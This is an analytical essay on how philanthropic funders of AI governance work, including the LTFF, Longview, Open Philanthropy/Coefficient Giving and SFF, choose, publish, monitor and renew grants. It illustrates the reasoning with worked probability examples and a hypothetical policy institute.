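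It is unclear how often the average mattered. According to one answer in Zhang's question session, two or three managers usually rated an application, with more for large or borderline grants. According to another, a single manager evaluated the vast majority of applications and the chair then checked the result. The managers also reported disagreeing more when a grant's path to impact was indirect, as in some governance work, so who read an application probably mattered more for policy applicants.

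Longview Philanthropy has a rule that two team members must find a grant exceptional. As published, the rule gives no weight to how strongly anyone else objects, though donors read the case against the grant before they decide. The rule suits hits-based giving, one of Longview's stated principles.

At Coefficient Giving, a grant investigator makes the case for a grant and a more senior colleague approves it. The two can discuss a difficult grant at length, which is an advantage over averaging numbers. But if the investigator isn't interested in a grant, the approver usually never sees a case for it. An LTFF manager guessed in 2023 that only three to six people at what was then Open Philanthropy had the authority to make AI governance grants, so one investigator's opinion of a strategy could greatly affect everyone working on it.

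### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method called the S-process, named after a computer simulation that turns reviewers' estimates into grants. SFF does not ask these reviewers, called recommenders, to agree. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, its funders choose six recommenders for each round, though the 2025 round had twelve. The recommenders read applications, enter their estimates in an app, and discuss them with the funders over a series of meetings. The funders can still reject the final recommendations.

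For each applicant, a recommender states the value of the first dollar and the total beyond which more money would be useless. They can also adjust how quickly the value falls between those two points. Only the relative values matter, so a recommender who rates everything twice as high as a colleague gets no extra influence. Funders rate the recommenders in the same way, stating how much they value letting each one direct the first dollar and how quickly that value falls. The simulation then allocates the money in small steps, typically $1,000. At each step, a funder's money goes to the recommender the funder currently values most, and then to the applicant that recommender currently values most.

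Suppose a funder has $300,000 to divide between two applicants, Larkfield and a training course for officials, and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. To keep the example short, the simulation allocates $50,000 at a time, with Ana and Ben taking turns. Ana values each successive $50,000 for Larkfield at 10, 6 and 2, and for the course at 5, 4, 3 and 2. Ben sees no value in Larkfield and rates the course at 8, 7, 5 and 4.

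| Step | Who directs the $50,000 | Value of the next $50,000 to Larkfield | Value of the next $50,000 to the course | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 10 | 5 | Larkfield |
| 2 | Ben | 0 | 8 | Course |
| 3 | Ana | 6 | 4 | Larkfield |
| 4 | Ben | 0 | 7 | Course |
| 5 | Ana | 2 | 3 | Course |
| 6 | Ben | 0 | 4 | Course |

Larkfield receives $100,000 and the course $200,000. At step 5, Ana switches to the course because Larkfield already has most of what she thinks it can use. If Ben had given the course nothing, she would have valued its first $50,000 at 5 and still switched. In this example, then, Ben's choices affect the course's total but not Larkfield's.

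Suppose Ben thinks Larkfield's rule would do harm and rates its first $50,000 at −10. His rating and Ana's average zero, so a funder that allocated money by average value would give Larkfield nothing. In the S-process as described here, Ben can decline to give Larkfield money and can try to change Ana's mind in a meeting, but he cannot cancel her choice. SFF intended this, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022) says the method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that excite all of them.

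Zhang doubted that SFF's method worked well. He thought SFF's grants varied a lot in quality and some were rather bad, and he had not seen enough outstanding successes to make up for them. He was comparing SFF with his own fund while asking the public for donations, and he said he knew less about SFF than about Open Philanthropy. Still, if SFF's method lets through more bad grants, SFF would have to show that it also finds more excellent ones.

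### Disagreement and deference

An example with invented numbers shows how these methods differ. One project is excellent but unusual, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of recognising that it is excellent. Another is harmful, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of mistaking it for excellent. Assume that SFF and Longview each have six reviewers who judge independently, and that the LTFF has three. LTFF reviewers give a project a 5 if they think it is excellent. Otherwise, they give the unusual project a 1 and the harmful one a −2.

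| Method | Excellent project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| SFF: at least one of six is excited | 74% | 47% |
| Longview: at least two of six find it exceptional | 34% | 11% |
| LTFF: three scores average above 2.9 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Coefficient Giving: investigator and approver both agree | 4% | 1% |
| Any of these, if all reviewers copy the same insider | 20% | 10% |

The danger at SFF is smaller than the numbers suggest, because one excited recommender controls only part of the money and colleagues may talk them out of a mistake. The numbers also leave out what the other funders learn from longer investigations. But they show that no method is best for every kind of grant. If the worst outcome is a wasted $50,000, it makes sense to let one enthusiast decide. An average or a second approval is safer for a campaign that might produce a harmful law.

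The last row of the table, where every reviewer relies on the same person, is the most worrying for AI governance. All four methods then give that person's opinion, and agreement among six reviewers is no stronger evidence than the view of one. Few grantmakers have worked in Congress, so most have good reason to ask people who have. One SFF recommender told a Washington advocacy group that they had mainly deferred to what people in Washington told them. If Longview's staff consulted the same people, Longview's recommendation would add little to SFF's.

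Funders also rely on one another. An LTFF manager told Zhang's questioners that Open Philanthropy's opinion carried little weight in judging a project's value. But the manager spent less time checking for reputational risks if Open Philanthropy had already funded the applicant, and sometimes asked it to explain a decision briefly in technical fields where it had expertise. The LTFF wanted to reduce this reliance. Its part-time managers used Open Philanthropy's work because they could not investigate everything, but this made the LTFF more likely to miss any problem that Open Philanthropy had missed.

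Reviewers within a fund can also influence one another. At the ARM Fund, the LTFF's sister fund for AI risk, the other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before they give their own scores, according to *Our grantmaking process*. This saves them time and may teach them something important, but their scores will tend to move towards the investigator's. SFF's recommenders also read each other's notes and can revise their numbers after a discussion. A fund that recorded each reviewer's estimate before and after discussion could at least see how much of the final agreement came from it.

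Choosing different kinds of reviewers may help more. SFF changes its recommenders regularly, which Zhang thought made it harder for applicants to tailor their proposals to known tastes. Its 2024 round also had "Fairness" and "Freedom" tracks alongside the main one, with their own recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Reviewers with different political concerns probably know different people in Washington, but a funder would have to ask whom they had consulted to be sure.

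An LTFF manager hoped to use past grants to find out whether the fund should seek consensus or back anything that one manager was excited about. For approved grants, someone could use the scores to check whether those with one very high score and several low ones did better than those with three similar scores. But the fund rejected many of the applications its managers disagreed about most, because they scored below its threshold. To test its method fairly, the fund would have had to follow those projects too, or fund a few of them despite their scores.

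## What published grant writeups reveal

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for a new Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises the US government on AI and national security. The public grant page, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University*, introduces the founding team, gives reasons for the grant and lists four risks. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $443,732 over two years for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute separate from the Carnegie foundation in the Nunn-Lugar story. The page for that grant, Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, gives the amount, subject and lead researcher. It mentions an earlier grant and the open call through which Carnegie applied, but doesn't explain why the project was chosen.

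The Carnegie grant was much smaller, but grant size does not explain the difference in length. In August 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million for CSET, almost 90 times the Carnegie grant, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* covers it in a few sentences. A short page also does not mean that nobody evaluated the project. Staff knew much more about Carnegie's project than they published, because applicants to the open call had to explain their theory of change, track record and risks.

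### Eight writeups compared

The table below compares eight writeups from three funders. Four are from Open Philanthropy, including a two-sentence notice of two grants to the Safe AI Forum. Two are from the LTFF's report on January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal and colleagues. One of those two is about Palisade Research, which planned to assess and demonstrate dangers such as AI systems that can hack computers.

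The last two are Longview's announcements of its annual reports on the Emerging Challenges Fund, a small public fund it is now closing. Longview Philanthropy (2024) lists grants and amounts, and *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) describes six grants by type. The annual reports contain more detail than the announcements. The 2024 report, for example, summarises each project's theory of change and the host organisation's track record.

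| Writeup | Amount | Purpose | Reasons given | Risks named | Predictions or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy: CSET, 2019 | $55 million | Start a think tank | The director's experience and standing; a strong team; officials' need for good advice | Too early to give useful advice; premature regulation; the director leaving; unforeseen problems | Three broad goals |
| Good Ventures: CSET, August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support | None | None | None |
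| Good Ventures: Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | $443,732 | Research on international AI governance and AI companies | None | None | None |
| Open Philanthropy: Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 in two grants | Work on AI policy | None | None | None |
| Bergal and colleagues: Palisade Research | $98,000 | Start an organisation that assesses and publicises AI risks | The founder's security work, contacts and writing | His limited background in policy | None; the fund had not yet paid the grant |
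| Bergal and colleagues: GovAI, 2022 | $401,537 | Salaries and overheads for a new academic group | None | None | None |
| Longview Philanthropy: six European groups, 2024 | $733,000 | Help shape how the EU applies its AI law | Urgent need for expertise; value of independence from any single donor | None | None |
| Longview Philanthropy: six grants, 2025 | Not itemised | Policy and research, including US–China talks on AI and arms control | Two general tests: a clear public case, and a benefit from having many donors | None | None |

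Only two of the eight writeups name a risk, and none contains a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The "Goals and plans for follow-up" section of the CSET page lists three goals (tracking technology around the world, writing for policymakers and preparing people for policy jobs) but no plans for follow-up. When its funding was increased, CSET reported more than 50 full-time staff and over 120 reports. But Open Philanthropy made the grant because it hoped good advice would lead to better policy, and those figures don't show whether CSET changed any policy.

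One of the risks Open Philanthropy listed in 2019 was that CSET's director, Jason Matheny, might leave, in which case it wrote that it would have to reconsider its support. He left for the White House in early 2021, and Open Philanthropy made the $38.92 million grant that August. Perhaps it did reconsider and decided that his colleagues could run CSET well, but the short notice for the 2021 grant doesn't explain. Outsiders know to ask whether it reconsidered only because Open Philanthropy published the longer page in 2019.

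The 2019 page also records a worry that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, might bring about regulation that "could be premature and might be harmful". By 2024, Open Philanthropy was funding work on national AI policy. A dated writeup shows what a funder believed when it made a grant, before later events could influence its account.

When funders do report results, they may leave out most of the evidence. In its list of 2023 grants, Longview Philanthropy gives the outcome of a $100,000 grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative as "Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". That treaty dates from the 1970s, so Longview presumably meant recent talks about strengthening it. Many governments take part in such talks, so a reader would need the fuller update in the annual report to begin working out how much credit the grantee deserves.

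Claims about cost-effectiveness need similar support. In its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a $200,000 grant for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. It calls such talks "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to their goal. To judge this claim, a donor would need to know which other approaches Founders Pledge considered and how much good it expected from each.

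### What persuaded the funders

A new organisation has no results, so funders look closely at its leader. Open Philanthropy wrote of CSET that "Matheny's leadership contributes substantially to our case for this grant." Matheny had directed the US intelligence agencies' research organisation and sat on a national AI commission created by Congress. Open Philanthropy also thought he was unusually alert to the dangers of new technology and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

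That last point is about agreement with the funder, not competence. Agreement matters when nobody can foresee which policies CSET will have to advise on, because the funder has to trust the director's choices. But a funder can easily mistake shared opinions for good judgment.

Open Philanthropy's confidence in Matheny rested partly on "multiple conversations with leaders in the defense, intelligence, and policymaking communities". According to a footnote, these were in effect reference checks, so the people consulted spoke on condition of anonymity. Readers therefore can't tell whether they were former subordinates, friends or rivals, and praise from a rival would be much stronger evidence.

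Longview also relied on private opinions. In 2023, a researcher at Giving What We Can examined some of Longview's internal files. His *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) describes one grant for which Longview had consulted two independent experts and an earlier funder. The references for the people involved were "very positive". For an older grant, he agreed that the team had a good track record but noticed that Longview had recorded nothing negative about it. Experts can catch technical mistakes, but a reviewer can't easily tell a good team from an excellent one using a file that contains only praise.

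A grantee's earlier work is easier for outsiders to judge. The LTFF manager who recommended Palisade's grant wrote of its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, "I like his public writing on AI risk." Anyone can read the same articles and disagree, but the articles are weaker evidence of whether Ladish could run an organisation or persuade an official. The manager was usually sceptical of people who enter policy work without first holding a less sensitive job in a similar area, but made an exception for Ladish because he seemed to take the possible harms seriously and was making plans with more experienced policy professionals.

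Access to officials was the main evidence for Longview's European grants. The six groups had been "invited to help draft the EU AI Act's Code of Practice", which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's main AI law. Longview's announcement doesn't name the groups, but the invitations are easy to confirm once someone knows which groups they are. An invitation shows that a group could put its arguments to the people drafting the code, but not that the drafters changed anything as a result. Comparing successive drafts would be a first step towards finding out whether they did.

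Longview also wanted its public fund to support clear opportunities "that other philanthropists overlook". This matters because the first money a good project receives may determine whether it happens. But Townsend noted in 2023 that the same fund openly made many grants to projects that someone else would otherwise have paid for. Suppose the fund gives an institute $150,000 that a wealthy donor was about to give. The institute receives the same amount either way, and the donor can spend the $150,000 elsewhere. If the donor's next choice is half as good, the fund's money has achieved only half as much as its grant report suggests.

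There may also be a good reason why nobody else has funded a project. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), one manager explained that he was reluctant to fund doctoral students because most strong candidates find money elsewhere, so the fund's applicants are "disproportionately those whom other funders have chosen to reject". He made an exception for a student who was ineligible for most other funding. Similarly, a lobbying group may be short of money because many foundations can support only charities, or because several donors investigated it and found it ineffective.

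### How much stays private

Bergal and colleagues cover 327 grants, but the LTFF's managers wrote longer accounts of only 15. Just one of those accounts, Palisade's, was mainly about AI governance. GovAI received four times as much money as Palisade, but its writeup was one line long.

The 52 grantees left out of the report at their own request received about 12% of what the fund paid out. They averaged about $27,000 each, compared with $37,000 for all grants, so the omitted grants were not mainly the largest ones. Other grantees appear only as "Anonymous". One received $26,800 to help set up an AI governance division at an American think tank, and another received $12,000 for living expenses while waiting to join one. Outsiders can't tell from these entries whether the division opened or whether the second person took the job.

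Even when a writeup names the recipient, the grant can be hard to follow. The same report describes a $71,000 grant to Solomon Sia for "consultation and recommendations" on how the US regulates prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It also lists $138,000 for Sia to "lobby" the regulator and legalise these markets. These may be two grants, or one grant whose description and amount changed, so a researcher counting the LTFF's policy grants would have to guess which.

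Longview Philanthropy publishes an even smaller share of its grantmaking. Its public fund took in $1.5 million in 2025, roughly 3% of what Longview directed that year. In its first nine months, the private Frontier AI Fund paid out about three times as much as the public fund has granted since 2022. Longview offers the private fund's report to people considering giving over $100,000. The public fund's final grant report is due later in 2026.

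Published reports can also leave out important parts of the evaluation. Townsend found that Longview had considered possible harms or the case against a grant in almost every internal file that showed its reasoning. None of this appeared in the public reports on the Emerging Challenges Fund. He put much of the blame on his own organisation, which had written those reports with Longview's help. He thought the LTFF published less information overall but was more even-handed.

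Grantees usually see the text before publication. CSET's staff reviewed the 2019 page, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) showed grantees its reports. This helps catch errors but makes criticism awkward. The LTFF was sometimes blunt anyway. In 2021, one manager noted that a researcher's earlier work in another field had only six citations. Another manager had doubts about the leadership of Conjecture, an AI company that wanted money for a workshop, and suspected that the grant would free up Conjecture's own money for less useful work. Because of these concerns, he estimated that the grant was about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been. Donors can learn a lot from such remarks, but some good applicants will go elsewhere to avoid having them published.

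### Confidentiality and its costs

Publicly explaining a grant to a policy group can help the group's opponents. The LTFF wrote that Palisade's work "could increase political support for slowing down AI". If Palisade showed a congressional aide an AI system that breaks into a computer, a lobbyist for an AI company could quote the grant writeup and tell the aide that the demonstration is campaign material. This would give the aide a reason to doubt the demonstration, even if it was sound. If a funder published Larkfield's plan to get its reporting rule into a particular bill, the same lobbyist could lobby the committee before Larkfield did.

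Some grantees may also want to avoid association with a funder. In the note on Sia's grant, an LTFF manager judged that connections to effective altruism had gone from a "mild plus" in 2022 to a "moderate liability" in 2023, though Sia and his collaborator thought the connection still helped. This is one manager's impression of a different policy area, so it is weak evidence about AI governance. It also doesn't explain why 52 grantees asked for privacy. Some may have feared political attacks, and others may not have wanted an employer to know they were planning to change careers.

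Requiring a public report on every grant would exclude some worthwhile projects. In 2021, the LTFF offered to refer applicants who could not accept a public report to private donors, and it made some grants anonymously. These options kept such projects possible but made the public record less representative, because the most politically sensitive work is probably the most likely to be missing.

Secrecy also carries political risks. If a journalist discovers that an apparently independent institute depends on one undisclosed donor, the institute may lose more credibility than it would have lost by naming the donor at the start. Longview recognises the value of visible support in the second test for its public fund. Having more than 2,000 donors can help a group show that it is independent of large funders and industry, but only if the group tells people where its money comes from.

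Much of the burden of confidentiality falls on outside donors. Giving What We Can had far better access than most of them. It saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, and it spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated. But Longview had removed some sensitive information, including the calculation behind the size of one grant, and Townsend could not share the details of what he did see. Readers had to trust his assessment of a fund that his own organisation had helped to start.

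Giving What We Can could not tell whether an extra dollar would do more good at Longview's public fund or at the Long-Term Future Fund, so it planned to split its money equally between them. More disclosure might not have settled the question, since a policy grant is hard to compare with pandemic research even with complete files. A donor with only the public reports has less information and may not know that there was a case against a grant.

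The payout reports also cover only successful applicants. The LTFF turned down nearly 63% of applications in the period, counting those it rejected without a full review. Without the rejected projects for comparison, a researcher can't tell whether confidence in a leader predicts success. Open Philanthropy has decided not to publish in-depth grant reviews, which could have been another source of evidence.

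Funders could release more without exposing anyone. Larkfield's plan for a committee vote is sensitive before the vote but much less so two years later. A funder could also publish its forecasting record without naming grantees, which would give lobbyists nothing to quote. For example, it could report that it gave 40 outcomes a 70% chance each and that 25 of them happened, which would show that its grantmakers were slightly too hopeful.

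Townsend used public information to check Longview's forecasts for one grantee and found that it had done at least as well as predicted. Longview's own follow-up documents had not checked all of those forecasts. But in 2023, Longview's staff could choose whether to make forecasts for a grant. If they made them mainly for projects whose results were easy to predict, the published record would make their judgment look better than it was.

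## Check-ins and renewal reviews

When Open Philanthropy made its first grants, it expected to review each one in depth and publish the results, but it had dropped that plan by March 2018. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, wrote that staff would instead have short, informal conversations with grantees, note what they learned, and use those notes to decide whether to give more money.

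### Updates, lessons and impact

About every six months, a staff member phoned the grantee to ask what was working, what problems had come up and what the grantee planned to do next. Staff then reported three kinds of information internally.

Open Philanthropy defined updates as "new developments that either lower or raise our expectations" of a grant's impact, compared with what staff expected when they made it. Staff were usually unsure whether a grantee would meet its objectives, so meeting them normally counted as a positive update. A lesson was a change in the investigator's own view of how to give well, in one field or in philanthropy generally. Open Philanthropy expected lessons to be much rarer than updates, because an investigator who gave a grant a 50% chance of working might have no reason to change their views if it failed.

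"Impact" meant that a grant had made the world better or worse. Staff were supposed to use the word only for major milestones that they were reasonably confident had done good, at least in expectation. A new paper, a new employee or favourable press coverage counted only as an update. Staff were to quantify impact where possible, for example as the change in the probability of a global catastrophe over the next 50 years.

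Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical institute that wants AI companies to report serious accidents, gets its rule into a bill. That is a positive update. If the bill then loses a vote that staff thought could go either way, that is a negative update but probably not a lesson. If committee aides explain that they only trust drafts by former committee lawyers, the investigator has learned a lesson, because this applies to other institutes too. Passing the law could count as impact, but only if staff were reasonably confident that it would do more good than harm.

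Open Philanthropy applied the categories strictly. In April 2015 it funded the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which published 33 recommendations for American biodefence policy that October. Staff believed the report had influenced the 2016 National Defense Authorization Act. Speakers at congressional hearings referred to the report several times, and the CIA director cited it in a speech. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant, but Davis listed all of this as an update. Influencing a law suggested that the panel might eventually make the country safer, but staff did not claim that it already had.

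The example of a lesson came from a programme that helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. It aimed to place 150 farmers in 2016 and placed 58. Open Philanthropy learned that American farmers were less interested in hiring Haitians than it had expected, and that the visa process was too bureaucratic to sustain a flow of workers. It decided not to renew the grant, largely for these reasons. This was a lesson rather than just a negative update because it changed how staff viewed the whole approach.

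After the grant ended, two of the participating farms obtained another 59 visas. Davis wrote in a footnote that Open Philanthropy may have stopped too early, or that the programme may have already done the hard part by getting the first farms involved, in which case more money was unnecessary. The number of visas is consistent with both explanations. AI governance grants will rarely produce results as easy to count as visas.

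### Why it gave up in-depth reviews

Many foundations ask for detailed reports to confirm that grantees spent the money as planned. Open Philanthropy found these reports of limited value because a funder practicing hits-based giving learns little from a single failure.

Davis also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's policy, advocacy and field-building grantees had "only rarely" clearly succeeded or clearly failed. It did not expect most of them to have demonstrable effects on the outcomes it cared about most during a single grant. It had renewed three policy groups, including the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, after check-ins that produced no major updates. None of the examples concerned AI, but most AI governance grantees do policy, advocacy or field-building work. A renewal of this kind therefore suggests only that staff saw no clear failure.

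Even the one example of impact was uncertain. Campaigns against battery cages for hens had won pledges from over 200 American companies, mostly with $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Davis noted that much or all of this might have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before the funding.

### The current rules

The online copy of the 2018 policy now has an editor's note that some of it may be outdated. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes newer but similar arrangements. Investigators commonly contact grantees every six months, by phone or with a form. They may skip check-ins for some grants, especially small ones, and ask for more frequent contact or formal reports on others. The description does not mention the categories of updates, lessons and impact, so it is unclear whether staff still use them. It also does not announce a change in evaluation policy.

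By default, grantees do not have to write reports. The law sometimes requires them, such as for grants that involve lobbying and for some foreign organisations, so a number of AI governance grantees probably file them. A filed report is weak evidence that anyone has evaluated the work. Coefficient Giving tells institutional grantees that the annual reports one of its partners, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, requires play no part in renewal decisions. Coefficient Giving's staff usually don't see these reports, and it encourages grantees to spend as little time on them as possible.

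### The shortened renewal

Before a first grant, an investigator normally wrote a short memo to get senior colleagues' agreement that the idea was worth pursuing, a stage called "strong interest". Under the 2018 policy, the investigator skipped this stage for a renewal and did three other things:

1. try to answer the questions that the first investigation had left open;
2. score the predictions made at the time of the first grant;
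3. decide whether more work was worthwhile and whether the strategy should change.

One open question for Larkfield might be whether a small institute could get a committee's attention. The investigator might have predicted a 70% chance that Larkfield would publish a draft rule within a year and a 40% chance that a legislator would introduce it within two. If only the first prediction came true, the investigator has to work out why no legislator introduced the draft. Larkfield might do better in a state capital if the committee's chairman opposed all new rules for AI companies, but moving won't help if aides found the draft unworkable.

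These steps are sensible, but none requires the investigator to estimate counterfactual impact. A legislator might introduce Larkfield's rule after two other groups had proposed nearly the same text. The prediction would then be true even though Larkfield had made little difference.

Coefficient Giving now treats a renewal as another investigation, similar to the first but sometimes faster and focused on progress and the case for more funding. Staff may still skip the strong-interest stage if the new grant is not much larger than the old one, but senior staff must approve the grant either way.

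Coefficient Giving's farm animal team has published a more detailed guide, *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. Grantees seeking renewal send a two-year budget, their main accomplishments with evidence of progress towards the grant's goals, and new goals with measurable results. They may propose two budgets, but one must be no larger than their current budget, so staff can consider continuing the work without expanding it. Coefficient Giving's AI governance teams may have different requirements.

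### How accurate the predictions were

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016. One reason, senior grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser wrote in an internal document, was that staff could check whether the events they predicted happened about as often as they expected, even if they never learned whether a grant had caused a grantee's success.

In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) carried out that check. By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had scored 743 of these (382 true and 361 false) and marked 115 as not assessed. They had not yet scored the other 487.

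Prieto first looked at calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated investigator gives 100 events a 70% chance each, about 70 of them happen. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated overall, but only slightly more than half of the eight events they had given more than a 90% chance happened, so presumably five. Bad luck could account for some of this, though a forecaster who is right 90% of the time would get five or fewer out of eight only about 4% of the time. Events given a chance of 10% or less happened 12% of the time, when staff had expected 6%.

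A reader suspected that staff were overconfident in general, and Prieto replied by fitting a line to the calibration results. A slope of 1 would mean no general overconfidence, and a lower slope would mean the predictions were too extreme. The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1, which supports the reader's suspicion but doesn't show that the problem was large.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. An investigator who gives every event a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but the forecasts won't help in choosing between grants. Prieto therefore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast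 scores 0.25 either way.

Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. When about half of all events happen, the score can be split up as follows:

Brier score = 0.25 + calibration error − resolution

Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't, and it can be at most 0.25 here. Prieto put Open Philanthropy's at 0.037, which implies a calibration error of about 0.004. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting the events into two equal groups, one in which 69% happened and one in which 31% did. This is better than guessing, but a funder that relied on such forecasts to pick successful grants would often be wrong. Muehlhauser thought this was probably because staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. They could become well calibrated by learning to make less confident forecasts, but improving their resolution would take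 research on each question.

The sample has other weaknesses. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and could be generous in unclear cases without realising it. They often left predictions unscored until they wrote up a renewal, so the 487 overdue ones were probably not typical. Predictions were also optional, so staff may have chosen events that were easy to forecast. This may be why they predicted distant events about as accurately as near ones.

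The published results do not separate AI governance grants from other grants. Prieto reported that three quarters of Open Philanthropy's focus areas scored better than 0.25, but did not give each area's score. Even those scores would not have isolated AI governance, because Open Philanthropy put it in the same focus area as technical AI safety.

Many of the predictions also had little to do with impact. In the published examples, staff predicted that a grantee would hire analysts within three months, that a trusted expert would think its work "very good", and that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. An investigator who predicts a renewal can help make the prediction come true by recommending one.

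### Longview's questions

Longview Philanthropy says that it "thoroughly" investigates five questions at each check-in:

- Has the grant made the world better, and how?
- How has it performed compared with expectations?
- Has it changed Longview's views of this kind of work?
- Would Longview make the grant again?
- Should Longview consider renewing it in the next funding cycle?

The first three questions correspond closely to Open Philanthropy's impact, updates and lessons. The fourth adds a direct verdict on the original decision, which a grantmaker could give in two ways. Suppose Longview gave $200,000 to support a valuable law with a 20% chance of passing, and it didn't pass. Nobody who knew the result would make the grant again, but it may still have been a good bet given the information available at the time. Longview would learn more from recording both answers, since the difference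 between them shows how much bad luck affected the result.

When a grant comes up for renewal, Longview conducts "a fresh investigation". This is worthwhile in policy work because the original reasons for a grant may no longer hold. The law that the grantee supported may have passed, a sympathetic legislator may have retired, or another funder may now be willing to fund the work. An investigator who only checks whether the grantee kept its promises could miss these changes.

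The two funders may differ less in practice than their descriptions suggest. Coefficient Giving's renewal investigations are also supposed to resemble the original ones, and the Giving What We Can researcher who saw some of Longview's files in 2023 found forecasts that Longview had not checked in its follow-up documents. Longview does give donors a monitoring plan with each recommendation, so donors can at least ask whether Longview followed it.

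### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Open Philanthropy has funded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) many times, so GovAI is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn from renewals. Open Philanthropy supported the work of GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, at Yale University in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018. The main grants to GovAI since then are below.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
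| May 2020 | $450,000 | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 over two years | Research, and a route into the field for new people |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000, including later increases | General support |
| 2024, probably October | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | $1,000,000 in two grants | General support |
| February 2025 | $3,436,820 in three grants | General support and field-building |
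| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support |

These grants total about $15.8 million, including $69,732 for a research assistant and a workshop. The true total is higher, because Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* mentions another grant in May 2025 without giving its size.

Only the 2020 notice explains how Open Philanthropy chose an amount. Open Philanthropy's view of the basic pros and cons was the same as in earlier writeups, and a committee set the figure by combining its members' judgments. The notice doesn't report what the members thought or how far they disagreed. The next grant was more than five times as large, but Open Philanthropy said only what the money was for, that the grant followed the 2020 one, and that it was part of the AI focus area.

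Later notices use almost the same wording, as does the notice for a $713,000 grant to a different organisation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work on AI standards. Because the wording would fit any grantee, readers can't use it to judge how well GovAI performed.

Open Philanthropy later increased its 2023 grant to GovAI. The grant notice listed $1.5 million after a change in March 2024 and $3 million after another that July. Neither version includes a reason. Coefficient Giving has said that it may add money early when a grantee shows clear signs of success, and that may have happened here. GovAI may instead have hired more people or lost another donor.

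Some indirect evidence suggests that staff thought well of GovAI. Most of the money since 2023 has been general support, and Coefficient Giving later said in a call for proposals that it expected a solid record from applicants for this kind of funding. In 2020, Open Philanthropy also named GovAI as an example of two kinds of work it wanted to fund: research into which policy goals would help, and training for new people. The 2020 statement explains why it would fund such an organisation, but not what it learned from the earlier grants.

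It is also hard to tell how quickly support grew. GovAI received about $9.7 million in the nine months to June 2025, compared with about $6.1 million over the previous four years. But most of the notices omit the grant's length, and several grants made close together may cover different years. Coefficient Giving also directed more money in 2025 than in any earlier year and expected its AI governance funding to keep growing in 2026, so GovAI could have received larger grants even if its work had not improved.

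The internal renewal files may contain good evidence of GovAI's results. Open Philanthropy could have published some of it, such as how many of the people GovAI trained now work on AI policy in government, without revealing anything sensitive. It has repeatedly shown confidence in GovAI but published almost nothing about the reasons for that confidence.

### Whether light reviews protect weak grantees

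A weak group could keep its funding for years if policy groups rarely fail clearly and its funder renews groups that have not clearly failed. Open Philanthropy answers that a funder learns very little from one disappointing result when the group was always unlikely to succeed.

A calculation with invented numbers supports this answer. Suppose a strong advocacy group has a 20% chance of winning a major policy change during a two-year grant, and a weak group has a 5% chance. The funder begins by thinking that a new grantee is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the grantee wins nothing, the probability that it is strong becomes

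(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46%

Two years of failure lowers the funder's estimate by only four percentage points, and after three grants and six years without a success, it is still 37%. A funder that dropped every group after its first failure would lose most of its strong grantees.

A review can look at more than the final result. Suppose strong groups have a 90% chance of producing drafts that committee aides find useful, and weak groups have a 50% chance. If the aides say that a group's drafts were useless, the probability that it is strong falls from 50% to 17%. The funder would then learn more from a few phone calls to aides than from waiting six years to see whether a law passes.

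In the check-ins that Davis and Coefficient Giving describe, the funder talks to the grantee, who has an incentive to present the work favourably. The published rules do not require investigators to ask officials or outside experts as well, though the prediction about a trusted expert's opinion suggests that they sometimes do.

A funder can also learn from many grants together. If it supports 40 strong groups, each with a 20% chance of success, it should expect about eight wins. If the outcomes are independent, two or fewer wins would happen less than 1% of the time, so the funder should suspect that many of the groups are weak. In AI governance, however, the outcomes are not independent, because one election can defeat most of the campaigns at once. To judge the groups, the funder would have to compare those facing the same legislature, or wait for the politics to change.

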